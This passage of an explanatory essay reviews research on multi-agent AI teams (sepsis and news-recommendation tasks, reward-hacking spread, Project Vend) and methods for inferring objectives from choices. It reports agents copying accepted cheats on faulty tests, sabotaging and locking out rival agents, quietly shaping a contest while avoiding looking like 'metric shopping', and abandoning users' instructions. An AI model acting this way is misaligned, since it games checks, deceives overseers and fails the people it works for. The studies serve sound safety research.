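The other explanation is that agents who noticed a problem often failed to change the outcome. Agents ignored objectors and dropped them from emails, and they sometimes accommodated one another. When one agent suggested an unethical strategy, others added warnings or recommended documents that would help the client defend itself, but the strategy stayed in the proposal. In one software run, an agent designed a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced method but approved the strategy without mentioning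 the conflict.

Teams can neglect what only one member knows, even when ethics isn't involved. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favored the worse option, but each agent also had private facts, which together favored the better one. After a discussion, the agents voted. Groups built from Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups built from the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

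Shen and colleagues also varied the design of the consulting team. Across 90 teams of 3 to 16 agents, the choice between a hierarchy, a hub and a flat structure made little difference. The agents' instructions mattered more. Some teams mixed ordinary agents with agents told to ignore ethics. For every mixed team, a team with only one kind of agent scored at least as well on both business and ethics and better on one of them, so no positive weighting of the two scores would rank a mixed team first. This suggests that combining agents with opposed instructions wasted effort instead of producing a good compromise.

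In the main comparison, however, every agent worked toward the same goal. Their roles differed, but nobody had assigned one agent to pursue profit and another to pursue ethics. The gaps therefore don't come from a dispute between single-goal advisors, and they measure only a tendency, which falls short of an objective.

### Newer models and a safety lead

Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gaps except on news recommendation, where it raised the ethics score by about 0.21 for both single agents and teams. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team, and teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, which made them less effective than a single agent. Shen and colleagues also graded the GPT proposals against OpenAI's published rules for its models, and again found differences in only some scenarios.

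A follow-up found no steady improvement after Opus 4.5. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on the two software tasks, usually about 30 times for each model and team design. A project manager split the work among eight coders, who couldn't message one another. On the sepsis task, the most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap between teams and a single agent. Its teams' detection rate was 59 percentage points lower, which amounts to about 16 or 17 more missed cases among the 28 patients with sepsis in the test data. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On the news recommendation task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

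In the sepsis task, the program is instructed to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 across 100 patients and to catch at least 95% of the 28 cases, but it cannot do both. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500, so the budget covers at most 14 treatments, enough for half of the cases. Meeting the 95% target means catching at least 27 cases, which would raise the average cost to $1,445 per patient even if the program made no mistakes.

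The scores alone don't show how a team weighs money against lives. Treating one fewer patient raises the business score by 0.01. If that patient has sepsis, the safety score falls by 0.036; otherwise it doesn't change. A team whose program misses many cases might value savings highly, or it might have written a program that can't distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it. To tell which is true, a researcher would need to know which programs the team could have built but rejected.

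To investigate why teams scored lower on safety, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, whether any noticed that it harmed patients, and whether any tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. Across the five models, single agents scored 0.241 higher on safety than teams, but the difference fell to 0.039 when the researchers adjusted for the three behaviors. They call this pattern *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else.

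That explanation fits the transcripts, but the adjustment probably makes it look stronger than it is. The model that read the transcripts already had each program's count of missed cases, although it had to support its findings with quotations. The three behaviors also explained less of the gap on news recommendation, and there they explained it consistently only for Opus 4.7.

Experiments with different team designs give better evidence, because the researchers controlled who was responsible. Asking agents to review one another's code didn't reliably help, even when the review focused on safety. Telling every coder to take responsibility for safety didn't reliably help either, and neither did telling coders to report concerns to the manager. In the most reliable design, the manager wrote a document stating the safety requirements, and one coder became the safety lead, with authority to change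 any file in the project. On the sepsis task, these teams were about as safe as single agents. On news recommendation, they came within a few points of single agents with every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind.

The two parts seem to correct different faults. Appointing a safety lead made agents more likely to test the program and notice harm. The document didn't have this effect, but it raised safety scores modestly, apparently by making coders more cautious in their own modules. In the terms used for advisors, the lead makes sure safety enters the decision, while the document gives it more weight. Increasing only the weight on safety would do little for a team in which nobody had checked for harm.

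### Discussion among identical agents

A team can also change priorities without assigning subtasks. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with no specialized roles. The researchers gave six models a set of moral dilemmas and asked them to rate how acceptable an action was in each, from 1 to 7. A higher rating meant more willingness to break a moral rule for the greatest overall benefit. Each model first rated the dilemmas alone. Copies of the same model then discussed them in pairs or groups of three for six rounds, trying to reach a shared judgment, before each copy gave a final private rating.

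Groups gave higher ratings than single agents. The effect was strongest for "personal" dilemmas, in which someone directly harms one person, for example by pushing them, to help others. Keshmirian and colleagues found no significant change for "impersonal" dilemmas, such as those that involve flipping a switch.

The reported effects, 0.31 overall and 0.594 for personal dilemmas, are changes in the logarithm of the odds of giving a higher rating, not points on the seven-point scale. If a model working alone has a 50% chance of rating an action above 4, an effect of 0.594 raises that chance to about 64%. Ratings shifted for all six models, though for GPT-4.1 only in groups of three.

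Averaging the copies' original ratings, or taking a vote on them, would not produce a systematic shift like this. The discussion itself seems to change how much benefit to others the agents require before they accept harm to one person. The main comparison doesn't show whether the shift depends on having other agents to talk to, because an agent working alone might also change its mind after six more rounds of argument. Giving a single agent six rounds to reconsider would test that.

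The shift in ratings is better established than its cause. Earlier research on people found that groups become more sensitive to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues report different patterns for different models, including more impartiality between people and less respect for moral rules. Their results on one questionnaire are hard to reconcile. They report that impartiality rose when they pooled all the models, but their separate estimates show a significant fall for three models and a significant rise for none. Willingness to cause harm rose significantly for five of the six.

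The agents were rating short stories, and a model that approves of an action in a story might not carry it out. The finding still matters for a designer who plans to let copies of a model debate a trade-off, because the group may make it differently from a single copy that the designer has measured.

### When a check rewards breaking the rules

A team's priorities can also change while it works. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a correct program always failed it. They were instructed not to get around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete, so an agent that passed the faulty test had broken the rules.

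When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each program. Of the agents who saw a cheating program that had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the check accepts any program that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone who read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence. The sentence made clear that the check depended only on test results, but the rule against cheating remained in force.

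The agents in effect had two goals, to pass the tests and to follow the rules, but the check measured only one of them. This resembles a firm that rewards progress on only some of its goals. How often agents copied the same cheat also depended on how it was labeled. In one experiment, 96% copied a cheat marked as accepted, but only 68% copied it when the record added that an audit had reversed the decision and penalized the agent responsible.

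Rejecting cheats helped but did not stop agents from copying them. When Vaid replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer, the reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw the cheats copied them. Agents can still learn a working method from a rejected cheat. Warnings from honest teammates helped more if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the check had already accepted.

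Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors. One agent in each network always cheated, and nothing in the record was marked as accepted. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is less conclusive than the others because which agents had cheating neighbors was no longer random after the first round, and some problems may have made all agents more likely to cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. But in a separate experiment without a network, agents solved two problems in one conversation, the second with an empty record. When the first record showed an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% when the first record was also empty.

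A team's objective is hard to identify because the same agents, with the same instructions and options, make opposite choices depending on what the shared record contains. A ranking of the team's goals based on its choices before the first cheat was accepted would put honesty above passing the test, and would be wrong soon afterward.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. About 80% of Vaid's agents used one OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The difference does not consistently favor one company's models. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 copied one agent's cheats in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw, while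 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1%.

An arbiter can favor advisors that cheat even if it doesn't cheat itself. Hu and colleagues asked a manager agent to assign each task to one of four coders, based on their past work and how often that work had passed an unreliable check. The manager's instructions were to get correct solutions using little compute. Several models, when acting as manager, chose a cheating coder more often than an honest version of the same coder. Suppose a cheating coder passes 90% of checks but solves 30% of problems, while an honest one passes and solves 60%. A manager that relies on pass rates will choose the cheating coder, which maximizes passes but produces half as many of the correct solutions the manager was told to get.

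### Agents with incompatible instructions

Most of these trials gave all the agents a common goal. Anthropic also tested agents that had neither a common goal nor an arbiter. Three copies of the same model shared one server, where each had to translate the same program into a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. The researchers ran this four-hour trial 120 times with each model.

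Agents of every model tested soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. In many runs, one agent won by locking the others out, and in some, all but one gave up. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although agents sometimes locked the others out first. Agents that made peace often left an explanation and asked for a person to decide.

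In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents devised their own arbitration rule. They agreed to hold a contest and give control of the program to the agent whose language performed best. The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. Nobody had asked for the fastest program, so performance looks like a hidden objective that arose from the negotiation.

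A simpler reading is that the Rust agent proposed the contest because it expected Rust, a language known for speed, to win. In one run it had reasoned about which measures would seem neutral while probably favoring Rust, and had reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping." If Rust was always going to win, the contest gave the same result as letting the Rust agent decide. To tell the two readings apart, we would need to test a program that runs faster in another language and see whether the Rust agent still proposed the contest and accepted defeat.

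### A manager for Anthropic's shop

Outside controlled trials, there is one well-documented case of a company adding a manager agent to enforce a neglected goal. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that a Claude model ran in the company's offices. In the first phase, the shopkeeper agent, Claudius, lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts and free items. For the second phase, Anthropic added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, to push Claudius toward business goals. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval. This made Cash an arbiter between pleasing customers and making a profit.

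After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash turned down more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

The total cost of leniency can rise even when discounts fall sharply. Suppose the shop had been giving 100 discounts of $1 and 10 refunds of $10, at a total cost of $200. With 80% fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, it would spend $20 on discounts and $300 on refunds, or $320 in all. Anthropic reports the proportions but not the amounts, so the real total could have risen or fallen. We would expect fewer discounts and more refunds if Cash's rules dealt mainly with prices, because a refund leaves the listed price and its profit margin unchanged.

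The approval rate is also ambiguous. Cash approved eight requests for every one it refused, or about 89% of those it decided. This could mean that Cash was lenient, even though its rules demanded a 50% profit margin, or that most of the requests were reasonable. Claudius chose which requests to pass on, and having to ask may have led it to propose fewer unwise discounts. Reading the requests would be a better test of Cash's leniency than the approval rate.

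Anthropic says Cash shared many of Claudius's weaknesses because both ran on the same underlying model. It suspects that training models to be helpful had made both agents too eager to please. A second opinion is most useful when its errors are independent of those in the first. Suppose Claudius wants to grant 20 unwise requests. A manager with unrelated weaknesses that misses a fifth of such mistakes would approve four, while a manager with the same judgment as Claudius would approve all 20. The two agents sometimes missed the same problem. For example, both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

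The controlled trials suggest that sharing a model is not always a problem. Srinivasan and colleagues' safety leads made teams much safer, although they ran on the same model as the coders they corrected. Vaid's reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, although it ran on the same model as the agents that later copied those cheats. In both cases the model could recognize the problem, and its role prompted it to check. A manager built on the same model can help when an agent has missed a problem that the model would recognize if prompted to check. It can do much less when the model's own judgment is wrong, as may have happened with customers who wanted a bargain.

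This distinction is inferred from different experiments, and the shop's results can't confirm it because other things changed during the same period. Anthropic upgraded the model, gave Claudius better tools, improved its instructions and opened new locations, and employees grew tired of pressing for deals. The shop began to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of Cash. It gives more credit to a rule that Claudius must research prices and delivery times before making an offer. It also found a third agent, which made custom merchandise, more successful than Cash, partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

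A proper test would run several copies of the shop at once, with the same customers, tools and shopkeeper. Some copies would have no manager, some a manager built on the shopkeeper's model, and some a manager built on a different model. The researchers would add up the dollar value of all discounts, gifts, refunds and credits, so that a manager couldn't appear to succeed by replacing one kind of leniency with another.

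## Inferring the objective from a system's choices

When X published its feed weights, outsiders could calculate some of the exchange rates directly. For most systems, they have to infer the rates from the system's choices. Harsanyi's theorem gives a reason to try fitting a weighted sum first, although the arbiter may follow some other rule.

With two goals, an analyst can estimate the trade-off by offering the system a plan that scores one point lower on safety than its current plan and a few points higher on cost. If the system refuses 2 extra points for cost but accepts 4, a point of safety is worth between 2 and 4 points of cost to it. An offer of 3 points halves that range, and each further offer can halve it again.

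With more goals, each choice still narrows the possible weights, because the chosen plan's weighted sum must be at least as high as the rejected plan's. Real systems don't always choose consistently, so analysts usually assume that a plan's chance of being picked rises with its lead in the weighted sum. They find the weights that make the observed choices most likely, then check whether those weights predict choices they had set aside. The pairs need to vary, because if every cheap plan is also fast, analysts can't tell from the choices which of the two qualities the system values.

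### How a fair rule can look biased

Suppose the arbiter in the three-plan example picks the plan with the highest minimum score. Plan A scores 9 for safety, 2 for cost and 3 for speed, B scores 5, 6 and 5, and C scores 1, 9 and 9, so the arbiter picks B. This rule treats the three goals identically, but an analyst who assumes a weighted sum will conclude that the arbiter weights them unequally, because equal weights would favor C.

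- B beats A if 5s + 6c + 5v > 9s + 2c + 3v, which simplifies to s < c + 0.5v.
- B beats C if 5s + 6c + 5v > s + 9c + 9v, which simplifies to s > 0.75c + v.

A value of s can meet both conditions only if 0.75c + v is less than c + 0.5v, which means v < 0.5c, so speed must count less than half as much as cost. If it counted exactly half as much, B could at best tie with A and C. Weights of 1 for safety, 1 for cost and 0.2 for speed fit the choice, giving B 12 points, C 11.8 and A 11.6. The analyst would report that the system gives speed hardly any weight.

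The apparent bias comes from the plans' scores. A and C average 5 for safety, 5.5 for cost and 6 for speed. B is half a point above that average on cost and a full point below it on speed, so a weighted sum favors B over both only if cost has more than twice the weight of speed.

The analyst can discover the mistake by testing one more menu, with every plan's cost and speed scores swapped. The arbiter picks the middle plan again, which a weighted sum would do only if cost counted less than half as much as speed. No positive weights produce both this choice and the original one.

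A lopsided plan can also rule out a weighted sum. Offered (4, 4, 4) or (3, 8, 8), the arbiter takes (4, 4, 4). A weighted sum would give the same choice only if a point of safety were worth at least as much as four points of cost plus four of speed, but the choice of B showed that it is worth less than one point of cost plus half a point of speed.

The analyst can test for a weighted sum without estimating any weights, because adding the same amount to both plans' safety scores can't change which plan has the higher weighted sum. The arbiter prefers (4, 3, 5) to (2, 6, 5) because its minimum is higher, 3 against 2. Adding 5 to both safety scores, which are listed first, gives (9, 3, 5) and (7, 6, 5). The arbiter now prefers the second plan, whose minimum is 5 against 3, so it isn't using a weighted sum.

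Testing on many random pairs might miss the problem, since plans with a higher minimum also tend to have a higher total. The weighted sum could predict most choices correctly and fail mainly on lopsided plans, such as one that is very cheap but dangerous.

### What choices leave undetermined

Even when the arbiter uses a weighted sum, an analyst can't use its choices to distinguish the scale of an advisor's scores from their weight, because tripling the safety scores has the same effect as tripling the weight on safety. The analyst can avoid the problem by describing the options in units that don't depend on the scores, such as dollars and minutes of delay, and reporting how many dollars the system will spend to save a minute.

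Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which plan has the highest weighted sum, but in a fit that allows for inconsistency, larger weights mean more consistent choices. Under the logistic curve, a system with weights of 2 for safety and 1 for cost picks a plan that is one point better on cost alone 73% of the time. With weights of 4 and 2, it does so 88% of the time. Both sets of weights trade safety against cost at the same rate, so analysts who compare two systems should compare ratios of weights.

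Research on how to learn agents' values works within these limits. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only a function equivalent to the one that produced the choices. Its counterpart for groups, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), assumes near-consensus on what each value means, because the agents' weights would otherwise not be comparable.

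### Explaining choices by several rankings

If no single ranking fits the system's choices, an analyst might try several. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) count a set of rankings as an explanation if every option the system chooses is the best on its menu according to at least one of them. They show that N − 1 rankings are always enough for N options, whatever the system chooses, so an explanation of this kind can tell the analyst little.

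To see why, pick an option, b, that the system doesn't choose from the full menu. For every other option, write a ranking that puts that option first and b second. When the system chooses something other than b, the ranking that puts that choice first explains it. When the system chooses b, the menu must be missing some other option, and the ranking that puts the missing option first has b ahead of everything available.

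Suppose the voting arbiter that prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to P picks P when offered all three. Two rankings, P > Q > R and R > Q > P, together explain all four choices. But the system has three advisors, and none of them has the second ranking.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that, as the number of options N grows, the share of possible choice patterns that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain falls to zero. We therefore learn nothing from explaining choices among 20 plans with 19 rankings, but we might learn a lot if two rankings are enough, especially if a simple rule determines when each applies. In a well-known example, a diner picks chicken over steak, but picks steak if frog's legs are also on the menu, perhaps because frog's legs suggest a better kitchen.

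The number of rankings needed to explain a system's choices can differ greatly from its number of advisors. Suppose 100 options are ordered from left to right, and a system always picks the middle one from any odd-sized menu of them. Explaining its choices takes more than 40 rankings. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two opposed rationales, which the chooser balances every time, may explain this behavior better. Their method therefore suits an arbiter that switches between advisors, such as a scheduler, much better than one that compromises between them.

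*Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* allows for compromise by letting the chooser combine several utility functions in a way that depends on the menu. Under an added assumption about scale, it shows that at most five "reasons" are generally enough for each "mistake". That still leaves a lot of flexibility, so a model that fits the observed choices well also needs to be tested on new ones.

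### One utility function or a bargain between two people

Economists have the most experience with this problem because they have studied how couples make choices. The traditional model treats a couple as maximizing a single utility function. The *collective* model instead assumes that two people with different preferences reach an efficient (Pareto-optimal) bargain.

If a couple has a single utility function, they pool income they haven't earned from work, such as benefits. Pollak explains that their spending should then depend on the total, not on who receives it. This is hard to test because families in which the mother receives more of the income may differ in other ways.

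Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, studied a British reform of the late 1970s that moved a substantial child allowance from fathers to mothers. They found that spending on children's clothing rose afterwards. Later research found a similar shift, but not among couples without children, so a general change in shopping habits is a less likely explanation.

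Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, tested both models on surveys of Canadian households by examining how purchases respond to prices. Suppose the price of coffee rises by a cent and a couple gets just enough extra income to stay as well off as before. If the couple has one utility function, the change in how much tea it buys must equal the change in how much coffee it would buy if the price of tea rose by a cent instead, with the same kind of compensation.

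Bargaining can break this symmetry because prices may affect how much influence each partner has. An efficient couple still maximizes a weighted sum of two utilities, but the weights change with prices. Two people have only one relative weight between them, which limits how their purchases can depart from symmetry. If one price change shifts that weight twice as much as another, its extra effect on every purchase is twice as large.

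Browning and Chiappori found that couples failed the symmetry test but people living alone passed it. This comparison serves as a check on the method, because a faulty survey or formula would probably have made people living alone fail too. Couples also failed the test of income pooling but passed every test of an efficient bargain.

Passing a test of efficient bargaining doesn't prove that a couple bargains efficiently, and some households clearly don't. In Burkina Faso, families use less labor and other inputs on plots that women farm than on comparable plots that men farm, so they could grow more by moving some inputs to the women's plots. *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors* (Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori, 2006) examines what such tests can establish when researchers observe *distribution factors*, which affect bargaining power without affecting preferences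 or the total budget.

An engineer could create a distribution factor on purpose, for example by moving part of a fixed, shared computing budget from a safety agent to a cost agent. If the team could still carry out all the same plans but chose a different one, its choices would depend on who controls the resources as well as on the outcomes. Unlike the economists, the engineer could run the same team under both allocations.

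### Measuring the utilities of language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) fitted utilities to the choices of 23 language models. The models chose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

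The researchers estimated exchange rates by offering different quantities of the same good and fitting the formula U = a ln N + b, where N is the quantity and a and b describe how the model values that good. They reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Because the formula is logarithmic, small changes in the fitted values can change these rates substantially. If a is the same for both countries, a rate of 10 means that the two values of b differ by 2.3a. Halving that difference reduces the rate to about 3.2.

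*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the exchange rates between outcomes change with the task. Five models compared 50 outcomes while answering a neutral question or writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The overall order barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But for the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five tasks' exchange rates was 2.47 times the smallest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing a death for six of seven world regions in school essays, but for none in news articles, Reddit posts or neutral answers.

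Noise accounts for some of this spread, since the largest of five imprecise estimates exceeds the smallest even if the true rate never changes. The method can also exaggerate shifts. Choices reveal only differences in utility, so Trhlik and colleagues set "no change" to zero and calculated ratios from that baseline. An outcome with a utility near zero can then produce a huge ratio. This may help explain the most extreme shifts, which averaged 38-fold at the 95th percentile, but it is less likely to explain the median.

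Other researchers question whether one ranking is enough. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether a model has a fixed order of seven moral principles. For every pair of principles, the model must agree with the order at least half the time under the looser standard and at least 90% of the time under the stricter one.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models on moral dilemmas, jokes, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They used a demanding form of consistency, under which a model that picks P over Q 60% of the time and Q over R 70% of the time must pick P over R at least 70% of the time. Every model violated this condition more than it would if it followed a single ranking with equal noise for every option.

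The formula that Mazeika and colleagues used gives each outcome its own amount of noise, so it can violate this condition even with a single ranking. But it can't explain a stable cycle, and Chawla and colleagues found some. In one, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it chose to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

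A mixture of up to five rankings often predicted new pairs better than one ranking did. Testing on new pairs guards against the empty explanations that Kalai and colleagues described. The number of rankings needed varied widely. Gemma 4 31B needed one for moral dilemmas, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of 4.9. That is close to the limit of five, where the method had become less reliable in tests on artificial data.

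Choices that take several rankings to explain do not necessarily reflect several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 also needed about three rankings for city populations, which are a matter of fact. Some of these rankings placed Denver third among the 50 cities, while the most heavily weighted one placed it 41st. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to confusion about particular cities. An analyst who found three rankings in a delivery system's choices would need to check whether its advisors had different goals or the system had poor information about some routes.

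Limited planning can cause a similar misreading. Suppose an agent values other people's gains as highly as its own, but considers only the next step. It refuses to give up 3 points now to earn others 10 points later. An analyst who assumes it plans ahead will conclude it is selfish. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) therefore estimates preferences and decision errors together. Its formula covers an agent's own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment, and allows for short-sightedness, repetition and random lapses.

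They tested it in three games that set private gain against shared benefit. Models fitted in one game helped predict choices in the others, but preferences measured with standard questionnaires didn't consistently predict play. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, whose fitted rankings predicted held-out choices well, also tested whether the rankings affected behavior. It gave models tasks in a competition and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. The study compared entries written for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes over 8,400 paired prompts and found that the preferences did not act as incentives. A ranking that predicts further answers to the same kind of question may therefore be a poor guide to what a model will work for.

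### Whole teams

No published study appears to have fitted exchange rates to the choices of a whole team of agents. *Human Values Matter* (2026) notes that researchers have studied the values of single models far more than how the values of a population of agents affect collective outcomes. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), the existing studies of groups use different definitions of alignment, so their results don't provide a common measure.

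Keshmirian and colleagues come closest. Their groups rated moral dilemmas and answered a questionnaire designed to separate sensitivity to consequences, respect for moral norms and a preference for inaction. When the researchers pooled all the models, discussion produced a significant change in only one of four types of scenario, and that change was barely significant (p = 0.045). In that type, the action both produced the best result and respected the norm, so the change can't show how much of one the groups would give up for the other.

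In the sepsis task, researchers could directly measure how much a team values catching a case by offering it two finished programs for the same 100 patients. One would cost $900 per patient and miss ten cases, and the other would cost $1,100 per patient and miss six. The second costs $20,000 more in total and catches four more cases, so a team that picks it values catching a case at $5,000 or more. Varying the prices would narrow the range, and offering the same pairs to a single agent would show how much working as a team changes that value. The researchers would have to clear the team's shared record between choices, since Vaid's agents changed their behavior after seeing what their teammates had done.

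The amount of data needed would be manageable. Trhlik and colleagues collected 122,500 choices per model, but they were ranking 50 outcomes in five contexts. Three goals have only two independent exchange rates, and researchers could probably estimate them from a few hundred well-chosen pairs. If three agents discussed each pair for six rounds, 300 pairs would take 5,400 messages. The researchers would then need to check whether the fitted rates predict the programs the team writes itself, because a team might pick the safer of two finished programs and still forget to test its own for missed cases.
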